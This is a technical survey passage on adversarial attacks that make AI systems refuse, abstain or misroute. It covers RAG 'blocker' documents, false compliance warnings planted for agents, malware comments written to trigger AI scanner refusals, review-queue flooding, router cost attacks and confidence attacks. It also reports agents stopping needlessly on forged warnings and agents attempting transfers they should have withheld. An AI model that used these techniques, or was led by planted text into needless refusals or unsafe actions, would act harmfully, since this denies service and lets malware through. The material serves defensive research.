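Two existing defences lowered the success rate of the template attack but left the filter catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocking more than 10% of harmless ones, even without an attack. Inspecting the template file is a better remedy. An attacker who can write to files on the victim's computer could do worse things than provoke refusals, so the main advantage of this attack is that the refusals look like the provider's policy. The filters date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

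### Documents that jam a retrieval system

Adding a document to a collection that a model reads is easier. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system converts the user's question and every document in the collection into lists of numbers, picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and passes them to a language model along with the question. If the collection contains web pages, reviews or customer feedback, outsiders can contribute to it. Shafran and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary.

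In the attack by Shafran and colleagues, the attacker adds a single "blocker" document for each question and can edit it repeatedly, but can't change the other documents. The blocker contains one part that gets it retrieved and another that makes the model decline to answer. To find the text that triggers the refusal, a program changes one fragment at a time, sends the question to the target system, and keeps the change that brings the reply closest to a standard refusal. The researchers aimed for three kinds of refusal, which cited a lack of information, a risk of harm or a risk of spreading falsehoods.

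Across six small open models, the blockers stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had answered before. The system retrieved more than 97% of the blockers for their intended questions and never retrieved one for a different question, so an operator who tested it on other questions would not notice the attack.

The blockers were gibberish, however, and gibberish is easy to detect. The usual measure of how unusual a text is for a language model is its perplexity. The model predicts each of the $n$ fragments of the text from the ones before it. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came in place $i$, the perplexity is

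$$
\left(\frac{1}{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n}\right)^{1/n} ,
$$

which is high if the predictions are poor. Blockers had an average perplexity of 291, against 16 for ordinary documents. They also worked poorly on models other than the one they were made for, blocking at most 19% of questions on the other small models and at most 13% on larger ones. An attacker would thus have to send the target system a long series of queries and leave behind a document that a simple outlier detector could find.

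### Blocking documents that read normally

TabooRAG, the attack that Li and colleagues published in March 2026, removes both weaknesses. A language model writes an ordinary-looking document that connects the subject of the question with a risk, for example a made-up court order that protects the identity of the person the question is about. When the target model reads the document, its safety training leads it to refuse because of that risk, even though the document contains no instruction to refuse.

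The attacker never contacts the target system. A substitute system with its own retriever and language model tests each draft $d$, which counts as finished when

$$
V(d) = \mathbb{1}[\text{fewer than 3 documents rank above } d] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the substitute model refuses}]
$$

equals 1. If a draft fails, the writing model learns why and tries again. It also keeps a library of approaches that have worked on similar questions. This takes about nine model calls per question, compared with more than 3,900 for the jamming attack in the same study.

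Li and colleagues tested the documents on nine target models with 200 questions from each of three public datasets, counting only questions that the model had answered without the attack. Even when a filter screened new documents for planted instructions, the attack blocked 62.1% of questions on average, ranging from 45% to 81%. The best competing attack in each setting averaged 37.1%. Without the filter, competing attacks that used explicit instructions could do better, blocking up to 99% of questions in one dataset, but the filter caught nearly all of their documents.

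The documents also transferred between models. Those that Li and colleagues prepared on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, blocked 83.3% of questions on GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse much the same categories of content. As evidence, they show that the same documents tend to succeed on models from different companies. Given one document that blocked a model and one that didn't, results on other companies' models correctly predicted which one had blocked it about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shared safety training is a plausible cause, but some documents may simply be more convincing than others, which would produce the same pattern.

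A retrieval system can fail to answer because the planted document has pushed out the ones containing the answer. To test this, Li and colleagues put all the answer-bearing documents back into the text the model read. TabooRAG still blocked between 53% and 78% of questions in one dataset, so missing evidence can't be the main cause. They also looked at 212 cases where a model had replied "I don't know", a phrase the system's instructions prescribed. Without that instruction, 206 of the replies became explicit refusals. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that can no longer use the prescribed phrase has to decline in other words, whatever its reason. Still, the two tests together make protective refusal the most likely explanation for most of the blocked questions.

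A language model rated 85% of the questions as far from any sensitive subject. The perplexity of the planted documents overlapped with that of ordinary ones, so a detector for unusual text would have had little basis for telling them apart.

Other defences did somewhat better, but none worked on all three datasets. With GPT-5.2 as the target, rephrasing the question before the search cut the attack's success rate from 68.5% to 43.8% on one dataset but made almost no difference on the others. A fake-news classifier cut it from 76.3% to 53.7% on another dataset. Asking a second model whether the retrieved documents justified the refusal barely helped, because the planted document did appear to justify it. Such a check can work only if it uses evidence the attacker couldn't have written.

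These experiments all used public test collections, and each document targeted one known question. An attacker who can't predict what people will ask would need many documents, but someone who wants to suppress a particular fact can usually guess the question.

### False warnings to agents

Agents that carry out tasks can also refuse, leaving an email unsent or a report unpublished, but more often they go ahead when they should stop. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated office, shopping and banking tasks. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting records, gives it a good reason not to. On average, agents responded correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but in only 59.1% of those where they should not. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the customer's rebooking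 instructions contradicted each other.

A developer who sees such results may respond by telling the agent to be more careful. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tests how an attacker can exploit that instruction. The attacker can write only in places that carry no authority, such as the body of a document or a notes field, and plants a false compliance warning there that forbids any further action. The official records still show that the task is approved. Malware authors use a similar channel to plant text meant to make an AI analyst refuse.

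Xiao used the 63 task pairs from *AgentAbstain* that involve conflicting evidence or risks that emerge during the work. In 51 of them, the agent would read the planted text. In the other 12, the software discarded the text because it accepted only data in fixed fields. The table shows how often an agent completed the normal task but failed the same task when it contained a false warning.

| Model | Original instructions | Told to put caution first |
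|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest model to fool under its original instructions but the easiest under instructions to be more cautious. With both sets of instructions, it completed 96% of the tasks that contained no warning, so a developer who tested the cautious version only on normal tasks would have concluded that the added caution had no downside.

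The rise for GPT-5.4 is smaller partly because of how Xiao counts successful attacks. An attack counts only if GPT-5.4 could otherwise complete the task, and the cautious instruction also lowered its completion of normal tasks from 88% to 71%. Among the tasks it could complete without a warning, the share that the warning stopped rose from about 31% to 58%.

The cautious instruction was extreme. It told the agent to look for any sign of risk and, if it found one, to stop and report to the user. An agent that stopped at a false warning was doing what its developer had asked, and a milder instruction might have caused less disruption. On the other hand, the planted notice was openly labeled as unverified and from an outside source, and a real attacker would probably not include that label.

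The wording of a warning seems to matter as well, but the evidence is thin. In seven tasks, the document really was under a legal hold, and the agent was supposed to stop. DeepSeek V4 Pro always stopped when the hold was announced with capital letters and prohibitions, but never when the document only stated the facts of the court case. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction, which could be chance. In a second group of tasks, about publishing documents, the gap disappeared for DeepSeek and reversed for Gemini. The version with capital letters also contained an explicit order not to proceed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of alarming words from that of clear instructions. If the pattern is real, an agent that responds to tone will obey forged warnings written in alarming language and overlook real holds that are stated plainly.

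### Checking a warning before obeying it

Xiao's remedy is for the agent to verify a warning before it abstains. Each record is labeled with the trustworthiness of its source. If a warning comes only from an unverified source, the agent must look for support in an official record, a verification tool or the content itself, and it abstains only if it finds support. A document that really contains private medical data remains off limits, regardless of who points this out.

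The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed despite a false warning. Xiao ran 15 tasks on analysing documents and 16 on publishing them.

| Model | Analysis: original | Analysis: caution | Analysis: verification | Publishing: original | Publishing: caution | Publishing: verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80 | 27 | 100 | 69 | 19 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 33 | 73 | 50 | 31 | 38 |
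| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 13 | 100 | 81 | 38 | 75 |

Verification made little difference compared with the original instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained three tasks in analysis, and every other change was at most two tasks in either direction. Verification looks much better than the cautious instruction, except for GPT-5.4 in publishing, but most of that improvement comes from removing the harm the cautious instruction caused. These samples are too small to show whether verification is better than the original instructions.

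Verification must also preserve justified refusals. Xiao gave the agents seven publishing tasks with confidential content and counted how often they disclosed it. Disclosures fell from four under the original instructions to one with verification for Gemini 3 Flash, and from three to two for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but rose from two to three for GPT-5.4. All of these counts are too high for a system that handles medical records, and the changes are too small to interpret.

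The remedy depends on records that the attacker can't alter. When Xiao forged only the trust label on the warning in the analysis tasks, agents abstained in at most 20% of cases, about as rarely as with unforged labels, because they could still consult the official approval. When Xiao changed the approval itself, they abstained in at least 93% of cases. Abstaining was correct given the altered record, but an attacker who can alter it can stop the agent at any time. The experimenter also supplied the labels. A company would need a way to attach them that outsiders can't imitate, and many of the documents that agents read, such as web pages, have no corresponding official record.

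### What extra caution costs

Besides Xiao's experiment, two results bear on whether a more cautious model is easier to block. Shafran and colleagues compared only three small models, but the one that a leading benchmark ranked most trustworthy, Llama-2-7B, was also the easiest to jam. Li and colleagues changed their retrieval system's instructions to stress safety. TabooRAG's success rate then rose from 61.6% to 81.0% on Llama-3-8B and fell from 69.3% to 56.8% on Qwen3.5-35B, while the average over nine models barely changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%. Caution evidently doesn't make every model easier to block, but it didn't protect these models on average.

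The case for caution is that acting wrongly can be far worse than stopping needlessly. In tests by Liu and colleagues, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have withheld, and it failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. Xiao's main experiment used only false warnings, so it doesn't show how many such mistakes the cautious instruction would prevent.

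The two sides can be put into one inequality. Let $q$ be the share of tasks with a genuine danger, $c$ the extra share of those dangers that a cautious agent catches, and $H$ the harm each would have done. Let $a$ be the share of tasks in which somebody has planted a false warning, and $B$ the cost of a needless stop. For Gemini 3 Flash, where caution raised the success of false warnings by 76.5 percentage points, caution pays if

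$$
q \, c \, H > 0.765 \, a \, B .
$$

Suppose one task in 1,000 is dangerous, caution catches an extra 30% of the dangers, and 5% of tasks contain a false warning. For caution to be worthwhile, each harm averted must then outweigh about 128 needless stops. A $5 million transfer easily meets that condition, but a summary with the wrong date does not. If no one plants warnings, $a$ is zero and caution has almost no downside for this model, but the attacker chooses $a$ and can raise it after the developer has finished testing. The loss $B$ from a needless stop is small if a user is waiting to confirm the action, and large if the agent works overnight and nobody sees its question until morning.

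A general instruction to be careful doesn't account for these differences, so it makes more sense to require caution for particular actions, such as payments and deletions. Developers can't yet rely on agents to decide which actions need it. When there was a genuine reason to stop, the agents that Liu and colleagues tested declined 63% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as moving money or deleting a file, and 62% of those that only asked for information.

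## What happens after a system abstains

When an attacker forces a system to abstain, the harm depends on what the system does next. It can stop, let the input through, or pass the case to a person or a more expensive model.

| Fallback | What an attacker gains by forcing abstention | What the operator loses | Where it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or refuse | Denial of service | Working time, customers | A wrong decision is much worse than a delay |
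| Accept the input | A way in for an input the model might have caught | Protection, often without noticing | Accepting a bad input does little harm |
| Ask a person | Delay, and cases that nobody reviews | Reviewers' hours | Few cases, each worth several minutes |
| Use a costlier model | A larger bill for the operator, or a better model at the cheaper one's price | Money and computing capacity | The costlier model really is better at hard cases |

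Many systems combine these fallbacks. A scanner may send files it can't judge to a second program, which sends any it can't judge to an analyst, who may let them through if there is no time to review them. The last fallback is therefore often the most important, though the designers may never have chosen it deliberately.

### Stopping

If a system stops when it abstains, forcing it to abstain makes the service unavailable. This happened to the engine monitor under attack and, by accident, to the robotaxis during San Francisco's power cut. Stopping is still a sensible fallback when a wrong decision would do lasting damage and a delay would not.

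Abstaining works less well when damage grows during the delay. In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cisco Talos, a security research group, reports that the company's main cloud language model refused to analyse forensic data from the breach, which slowed the response. Apparently nobody had to trick the model. Records of an attack contain the same material as the attack, so a safety filter may not be able to tell an investigator from an intruder. An intruder who knew which model the defenders used could leave extra traces to trigger refusals. The defenders' best protection is probably to test a second model on such data before a breach.

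### Letting the input through

If a system accepts every input it can't judge, attackers have a reason to craft inputs it can't judge. This is a minor problem for a spam filter but a serious one for a malware scanner, and several groups of malware authors tried to exploit it in 2026.

Programmers build software with packages they download from public collections such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A poisoned package can run its code before anyone has read it. In the June 2026 attack known as Hades, the malicious code ran the next time Python started, even if the victim never used the package (The Hacker News, 2026). Many teams therefore have a language model read a new package first.

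The Hades packages contained text meant for that model. In *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, the original report by the security company Socket, Boychenko identified 23 malicious package files. SC Media reports that some were genuine bioinformatics tools that the attackers had infected, and others had names resembling those of popular packages. The JavaScript file with the malware opened with a long comment about nuclear and biological weapons. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so the text had no effect on the malware. In a package that Endor Labs analyzed, the comment filled the first 99 lines and the malicious code was on a single line below it.

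Socket inferred the purpose of the text from its content and position. In a passage from its report quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), Socket warns that a badly built scanner might refuse or reach a verdict too early. It adds that fixed detection rules and checks on a program's behaviour still work. This is evidence of what the attackers intended, but it doesn't show that any scanner failed.

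Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested several models on a similar file, an npm package from Shai-Hulud, the wider family of attacks that includes Hades. Anthropic's Claude refused in every setup Cohen tried. Google's Gemini refused when called through its API but found the malware when Cohen used the ordinary chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen all read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the planted text.

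The models that refused may still have detected the suspicious code. Cohen watched some of the replies as they appeared, and they were already describing the code when a refusal replaced them. Cohen concludes that a separate safety layer replaced the replies. If so, a more capable model wouldn't help, because the safety layer would discard its analysis too.

These results come from one file and settings the companies can change at any time. They show that planted text can stop a widely used model from delivering an analysis. Whether the malware gets in depends on the program that uses the model. A scanner that treats "no answer" as "nothing found" will pass the file, while one that sends refused files to another check may lose only a little time.

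Attackers with other aims have used the same idea. In August 2026 the security company ESET described a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. The group typically targets the transport and energy sectors (Markovic, 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*). The script was designed to install further malware, but it also contained a comment requesting forbidden help with weapons, a technique ESET named GuardBreaker. ESET describes what the attackers were trying to do but reports no scanner that the comment stopped. It also mentions an npm package that repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can read at once, which would make the model abstain without any mention of a forbidden subject.

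*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) provides the best figure for how often such text works. It surveys 84 malware samples in four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This isn't a refusal rate, because the survey also covers text meant to convince a model that the file is harmless. The earliest sample had a two-line comment of that kind, and at least four other attackers copied it word for word into nine more scripts. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it works.

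Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* tested false assurances of safety in short pieces of code and found that they backfired for most models below the frontier, making detection more likely. Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it has to be readable. A scanner can always read the text, but it still has to identify it as manipulation. The documents that blocked retrieval systems even though they read normally suggest that this will get harder.

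### A refusal is never a clean verdict

Cohen proposes counting a refusal as a null result and sending the file to other tools or to a person. ESET likewise says that missing output should trigger further checks, and that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe.

A little arithmetic shows how much this rule matters. Let $r$ be the share of malicious files on which the model refuses, $m$ the share it wrongly calls clean when it does answer, and $m_2$ the share of refused files that the fallback lets through. The share of malware that gets in is

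$$
(1-r)\,m + r\,m_2 .
$$

Suppose the model misses 5% of the malware it analyses, and planted text makes it refuse to analyse 35% of malware files. If the system lets refused files through, $m_2 = 1$ and about 38% of the malware gets in. If refused files go to a second check that misses a fifth of them, about 10% gets in. That is still twice the 5% that would get in without the planted text, because the second check misses more malware than the model does. If the system blocks every refused file, only 3.25% gets in, so the planted text works against the attacker.

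Blocking can also harm honest developers. A legitimate package for chemists or security researchers may trigger refusals, and someone could try to get a rival project blocked by contributing a comment that triggers one. Improving the second check is usually preferable, and that check needn't use AI. Cohen lists signs that exposed the npm package without a model, such as code that runs on installation in a package that supposedly contains only type definitions. The planted text is itself a sign, since few honest programmers write messages to a scanner.

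Sending every refused file to a person would also fix the vulnerability, but it would let attackers create as much work for that person as they like.

### When the reviewers run out of time

In the earlier example, a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are OOD. At the middle threshold, its detector flags 495 ordinary inputs and 80 OOD ones. If its reviewers can check 600 flags a day, they finish all 575 flags and have room for 25 more.

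An attacker now adds 400 OOD inputs a day, which don't have to do any harm themselves. The detector flags 80% of them, adding 320 flags. Reviewers now get 895 flags a day and can check only 600, so 295 go unreviewed. Traffic has grown by only 4%, but flags have grown by 56%. If a review takes four minutes, checking the extra flags would take 21 hours a day. About 32 planted inputs a day would have been enough to use up the reviewers' spare capacity.

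Write $\alpha$ for the false alarm rate and $\beta$ for the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The backlog then grows each day by

$$
9{,}900\,\alpha + 500\,\beta - 600 .
$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.8$, this gives the 295. A detector that catches more OOD inputs makes the flood worse, because it also flags more of the planted ones. Reducing false alarms helps a lot. If the detector kept $\beta$ at 0.8 with a false alarm rate of 1%, the reviewers would get 499 flags during the attack and could keep up.

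Backlogs also outlast the attack that caused them. After 30 days, 8,850 cases are waiting, and a new one takes almost 15 days to reach a reviewer. If the attacker then stops, the reviewers need 354 days to catch up, because they can clear only 25 old cases a day on top of the new ones. A team that normally runs at 96% of its capacity is very easy to overload, even though it looks efficient.

Most operators wouldn't wait that long. They could accept or reject any inputs left unreviewed at the end of the day, or raise the threshold so that fewer inputs need review. The loose setting from the earlier example flags 1% of ordinary inputs and 50% of OOD ones. If both rates change evenly between the settings, an intermediate setting that flags about 2.8% of ordinary inputs and 64% of OOD ones produces exactly 600 flags during the flood. The table compares the daily results if reviewers pick flags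 at random and always judge them correctly.

| Response | Flags reviewed | Original 100 OOD inputs that get accepted | Ordinary inputs rejected without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood, middle threshold | 575 | 20 | 0 |
| Flood, accept what is left over | 600 | 46 | 0 |
| Flood, reject what is left over | 600 | 20 | 163 |
| Flood, intermediate threshold | 600 | 36 | 0 |
| Flood, loose threshold | 349 | 50 | 0 |

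The loose threshold clears the queue but is the worst choice for security. It lets in more OOD inputs than accepting the leftover cases does, and it leaves reviewers with time for 251 more cases. An attacker who wants one OOD input accepted could therefore flood the system, wait for the operator to loosen the threshold, and raise the chance of success from 20% to 50%. The intermediate setting is better, but the attacker can respond by sending more inputs.

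Rejecting the remaining inputs keeps strange ones out but also turns away 163 ordinary customers a day. That may well be acceptable for an afternoon at a bank screening large transfers, but it would be a poor rule for emergency calls.

The true figures are probably worse than the table suggests, because reviewers get tired and don't pick cases at random. Before the flood, one flag in seven was a genuine OOD input from the system's normal traffic, compared with one in eleven during it. An attacker who can choose the planted inputs can undermine a policy of reviewing the highest scores first by choosing inputs with very high scores. Limiting how many cases each account can send to review works better, as long as the attacker has few accounts.

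This worry is oldest in intrusion detection, because an outsider can send traffic to a network just to set off its alarms. There is better evidence for how to generate false alarms than for how a deliberate flood of them affects a team of analysts, and the queue figures above are calculated rather than measured.

The queue can also consist of an AI agent's requests for approval, as in MITRE's chaff data entry. ESET points out that attackers could steer an agent towards actions that need human approval and exploit the delay. Adding approval steps for safety would then also create more opportunities for this attack.

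### Choosing who gets the case

Some systems learn which person or model should handle each case. Researchers call this learning to defer. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give a compact definition. Each expert $j$ returns an answer $e_j(x)$ and charges a fee $\beta_j$, and the best choice for an input $x$ is the expert with the lowest expected total cost:

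$$
r^*(x) = \underset{j}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(e_j(x), y) + \beta_j \,\big|\, x\big] ,
$$

where $\psi$ measures how bad a wrong answer is. A hospital might let a model read routine scans and send unusual ones to a specialist, whose time costs more.

An attacker can alter the input so that the case goes to the wrong expert, even if every expert would have judged the altered input the same as the original. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues tested this with small perturbations in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025). An untargeted attack sends the case to any expert other than the best one, and a targeted attack sends it to an expert the attacker has chosen. The attacker might want to overload that expert or, if the expert earns a fee for each case, to share the profit. For example, a corrupt specialist could get more referrals without changing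 anyone's diagnosis.

In the main experiment, the system classified CIFAR-100 images with the help of three simulated experts. One expert was good at only a few kinds of image, and the attacker knew this. The table shows the whole system's percent accuracy for an existing method and for one that Montreuil and colleagues trained to resist the attack.

| Attack | Existing method | Resistant method |
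|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 67.0 |
| To any wrong expert | 17.2 | 49.8 |
| To expert 1 | 54.4 | 62.4 |
| To expert 2 | 45.4 | 62.1 |
| To the weak expert | 13.4 | 64.8 |

The resistant method lowers performance by 5.8 percentage points when nobody is attacking and raises it by 32.6 points under the untargeted attack, so it improves average performance once an attacker alters more than about 15% of the images. For attacks that send everything to the weak expert, the threshold is about 10%. Few services receive that many altered inputs in normal times, but an average is a poor guide if the attacker picks the cases that matter most. When the task was finding objects in photographs, the resistant method lowered the score without an attack only from 44.4 to 43.9 and raised the score under the untargeted attack from 9.7 to 39.0.

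These experiments measure the quality of the final answers but not the workload or the fees, even though overloading and profit were among the motives. An attack that sends every case to the best specialist might leave accuracy high, or even improve it, while the waiting list grows, so an operator who watches only accuracy would miss it.

### Running up the bill

Companies that run language models face the same problem, but with money instead of specialists' time. A large model may cost many times as much per question as a small one, so companies use a router, usually a small classifier, to estimate how hard each question is. The router sends a question $x$ to the large model if the score $S(x)$ reaches a threshold, and to the small one otherwise. This works like an OOD detector, except that the score measures difficulty.

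Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) looked for short strings of text that raise this score in *Rerouting LLM Routers*. They used a search program to find each string without using any particular question, and the attacker puts the same string in front of every question. Telling the router that a question was complex didn't work well.

Shafran and colleagues attacked four open routers, which normally sent roughly half of the questions to the large model. With full access to the router, they used the strings to raise this share to between 88% and 100%. Finding a string took 6 to 31 minutes on average. When they instead prepared a string for each question on a different router, the attack redirected 11% to 100% of the questions that would have gone to the small model, depending on the two routers and the type of question.

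The answers did not get worse, and on school maths problems, where the large model was much better, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. This gives attackers a motive besides sabotage, because customers who pay the low price of a routed service can get the large model for every question while the company running it pays the difference.

How much an attacker can add to the bill depends on how much the router was saving. If the large model costs $k$ times as much as the small one and normally gets a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions, sending everything to the large model multiplies the bill by

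$$
\frac{k}{\varepsilon k + (1-\varepsilon)} .
$$

For $k = 10$, this factor is 1.8 if half of the questions already go to the large model and 7.4 if only 4% do. It equals the factor by which the router had reduced costs compared with using the large model for everything, so companies with the most effective routers have the most to lose.

Tests on commercial routers fit this pattern. Unify sent 49% of unaltered questions to the large model, and the attack multiplied its costs by about 1.7. OpenRouter sent only 4% to the large model. Nine of the 40 strings made it send every question there, which raised costs more than eightfold, while the other strings had no effect. NotDiamond already sent 82% of questions to the large model, so there was little left to redirect, and the strings redirected only 15% to 21% of the rest. The tests date from late 2024, and these services may have changed a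 good deal since then.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked the same four open routers in *RerouteGuard* and found that raising costs was the easiest of several aims to achieve. One router, which uses a fine-tuned language model to judge questions, sent nearly all of the altered questions to the large model. Its resistance depended on the attack, since in the earlier tests it had been the hardest of the four to fool on open-ended questions.

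A cascade runs a small model first and calls a larger one only if a decision module rates the answer as inadequate, so a forced escalation makes the system run both. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked the small model and the decision module together. Forcing escalation increased the amount of text processed by up to 149% and the running time by up to 109%. When they instead used the attack to suppress escalation, the system returned bad answers from the small model as final, and accuracy fell by up to 84.6%. They compare large-scale forced escalation to a denial-of-service attack because it uses up computing capacity that other customers need.

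### Defending a router

Any defence here has to be cheap, or it will cancel out the savings it is meant to protect. The strings that Shafran and colleagues found were gibberish, so a filter based on perplexity caught 97% of the altered questions for one router, with a false alarm rate of 3%. When they changed the search to prefer strings with ordinary perplexity, the filter caught none of the altered questions at the same threshold, and the attack worked about as well as before.

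Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on examples of normal and altered questions. It caught all the existing attacks they tried, with an average false alarm rate below 2.5%. That is a good result against known attacks, but the perplexity filter also seemed effective until somebody designed an attack to evade it.

A filter also needs a fallback for questions it flags as suspicious. If it sends them to the large model, the attacker gets what they wanted. If it sends them to the small model, honest customers whose hard questions look odd get worse answers, and anyone who can insert text into another customer's question can cause this deliberately. If it rejects them, those customers get no answer. For most companies the small model is probably the least bad choice, because a false alarm then only makes the answer somewhat worse.

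Shafran and colleagues also suggest looking for users whose questions go to the large model unusually often. This should work against a customer who wants a better model for less money, since the benefit only adds up over many questions from the same account, but it is less useful against a saboteur with many accounts. A spending limit caps the loss in either case. If one limit covers the whole service, though, an attacker can use it up early and leave everyone with the small model for the rest of the day. Separate limits for each account confine that damage to the accounts the attacker controls.

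## Attacks on confidence that leave predictions unchanged

Routers, reviewers and rejection thresholds all act on a model's confidence score, so an attacker can cause bad decisions without changing any of the model's predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a company that lends only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. If an attacker raises the model's confidence in its wrong predictions and lowers it in its correct ones, the company picks worse customers even though every applicant's label stays the same. The lender in Mirage falsified confidence scores by retraining its own model, but an outsider can do so by perturbing the inputs.

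### One error in four predictions

Suppose a model makes four predictions and gets one wrong. An attacker then changes the confidences but not the labels:

| Prediction | Correct? | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| C | Yes | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| D | No | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Before the attack, a user who acts on the three most confident predictions uses A, B and C, which are all correct. After the attack, the top three are D, A and B, and D is wrong, although accuracy over all four predictions is still three in four.

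The damage is worse with a fixed threshold. If the system answers whenever its confidence is at least 0.75, it answers A, B and C before the attack and only D afterwards. Coverage falls from 75% to 25%, and selective risk rises from 0% to 100%.

The area under the risk-coverage curve captures the whole change in one number, because it is the average selective risk over every possible coverage. Here it rises from

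$$
\tfrac{1}{4}\left(0 + 0 + 0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 6.25\% \quad \text{to} \quad \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \approx 52\% .
$$

### The ACE attack

Galil and El-Yaniv call their method ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. Let $\kappa(x)$ be the model's confidence in the label it predicts for image $x$. ACE first works out, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower $\kappa$. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$:

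$$
\tilde{x} = \begin{cases} x - \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x)) & \text{if the prediction is right,} \\ x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x)) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}
$$

The first line lowers the confidence and the second raises it. If the altered image gets a different label from the original, ACE halves $\epsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times. If the label still differs, ACE returns the original image.

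An attacker without access to the model can calculate the pixel changes on substitute networks and query the target only to check its labels. The changes can be smaller than in most attacks because no image has to cross the boundary between two classes. Even a partly successful attack does damage, because moving one wrong prediction above one right one makes the ranking of predictions by confidence worse.

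Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on five networks with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows the average selective risk in percent. The last column gives the value for a confidence ranking that puts every wrong prediction above every right one, which is $r(1 + \ln(1/r))$ for a network with error rate $r$. A random ranking would give $r$.

| Network | Error rate | No attack | Labels only, up to 1.3 levels | Labels only, up to 12.8 levels | Full access, up to 1.3 levels | Worst possible |
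|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 43.7 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3 | 6.9 | 18.5 | 30.1 | 55.3 | 55.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2 | 9.0 | 23.7 | 31.8 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9 | 6.7 | 21.0 | 36.0 | 52.2 | 56.6 |
| VGG16 | 26.5 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 29.8 | 57.2 | 61.7 |

With full access to the model and changes of about one brightness level, ACE nearly reversed the confidence ranking. Almost all of EfficientNetB0's 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The paper's introduction instead says that about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong, but the risk-coverage curve and the average of 55.3% both support the stronger claim.

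An attacker who saw only labels did less damage. At the smaller budget, ranking by confidence still worked better than a random ranking for every network except ResNet50. The substitutes were ten other ResNet50 networks, which probably explains the exception. At the larger budget, all five rankings were worse than random.

The full-access figures may slightly overstate the attack's effect. ACE often had to shrink its changes to keep the predicted labels the same, and the average change was about half a brightness level. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole levels, so an attacker who can only upload a file might not get the full effect.

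### Other ways of measuring confidence

A separate component for deciding when to answer gave no protection. SelectiveNet has an extra output trained to choose which inputs to answer. One version answered 64.8% of CIFAR-10 images and was wrong on 0.12% of them. After ACE, it was wrong on 7.96% of the images it answered, which means it answered nearly every image it misclassified (the error rate would be 7.98% if it answered all of them). Ignoring the selector and accepting every prediction would have given a lower error rate, 5.17%. ACE got this result by attacking the softmax confidence. Attacking the selector directly worked slightly less well.

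Another approach is a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. With full access and changes of at most 0.13 levels, ACE raised the average selective risk to 26.9% for a single ResNet50 and 13.4% for an ensemble of ten. At 1.3 levels, the figures were 55.5% and 51.1%, so the ensemble's advantage had almost disappeared.

In 2023, Ledda and colleagues found the opposite for ensembles, which were the least robust of the methods they tested. Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and allowed changes of up to 8 levels. They measured uncertainty by how much the members of an ensemble disagreed, or how much one network's answers varied when parts of it were switched off at random (dropout). The most effective attack lowered this uncertainty by pushing each image further towards the class the model already predicted. At the 8-level limit, the variance fell to around one millionth for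 ensembles and one ten-thousandth for dropout. The two studies are consistent if ensembles resist very small changes but not larger ones, although the studies also differ in their data and in what they measure.

The same experiments show why it is easier to leave the label unchanged. When an attack was also designed to change the prediction, the model became less certain as the image approached the boundary between classes, and more certain only after the image had crossed it. Pushing the image towards its current class avoids this initial rise in uncertainty and requires no information about which predictions are correct.

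Attacks that change the predicted label can also produce confident errors. According to *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), three standard attacks that changed pixels by one brightness level lowered both CLIP's accuracy and its uncertainty on most of 16 datasets.

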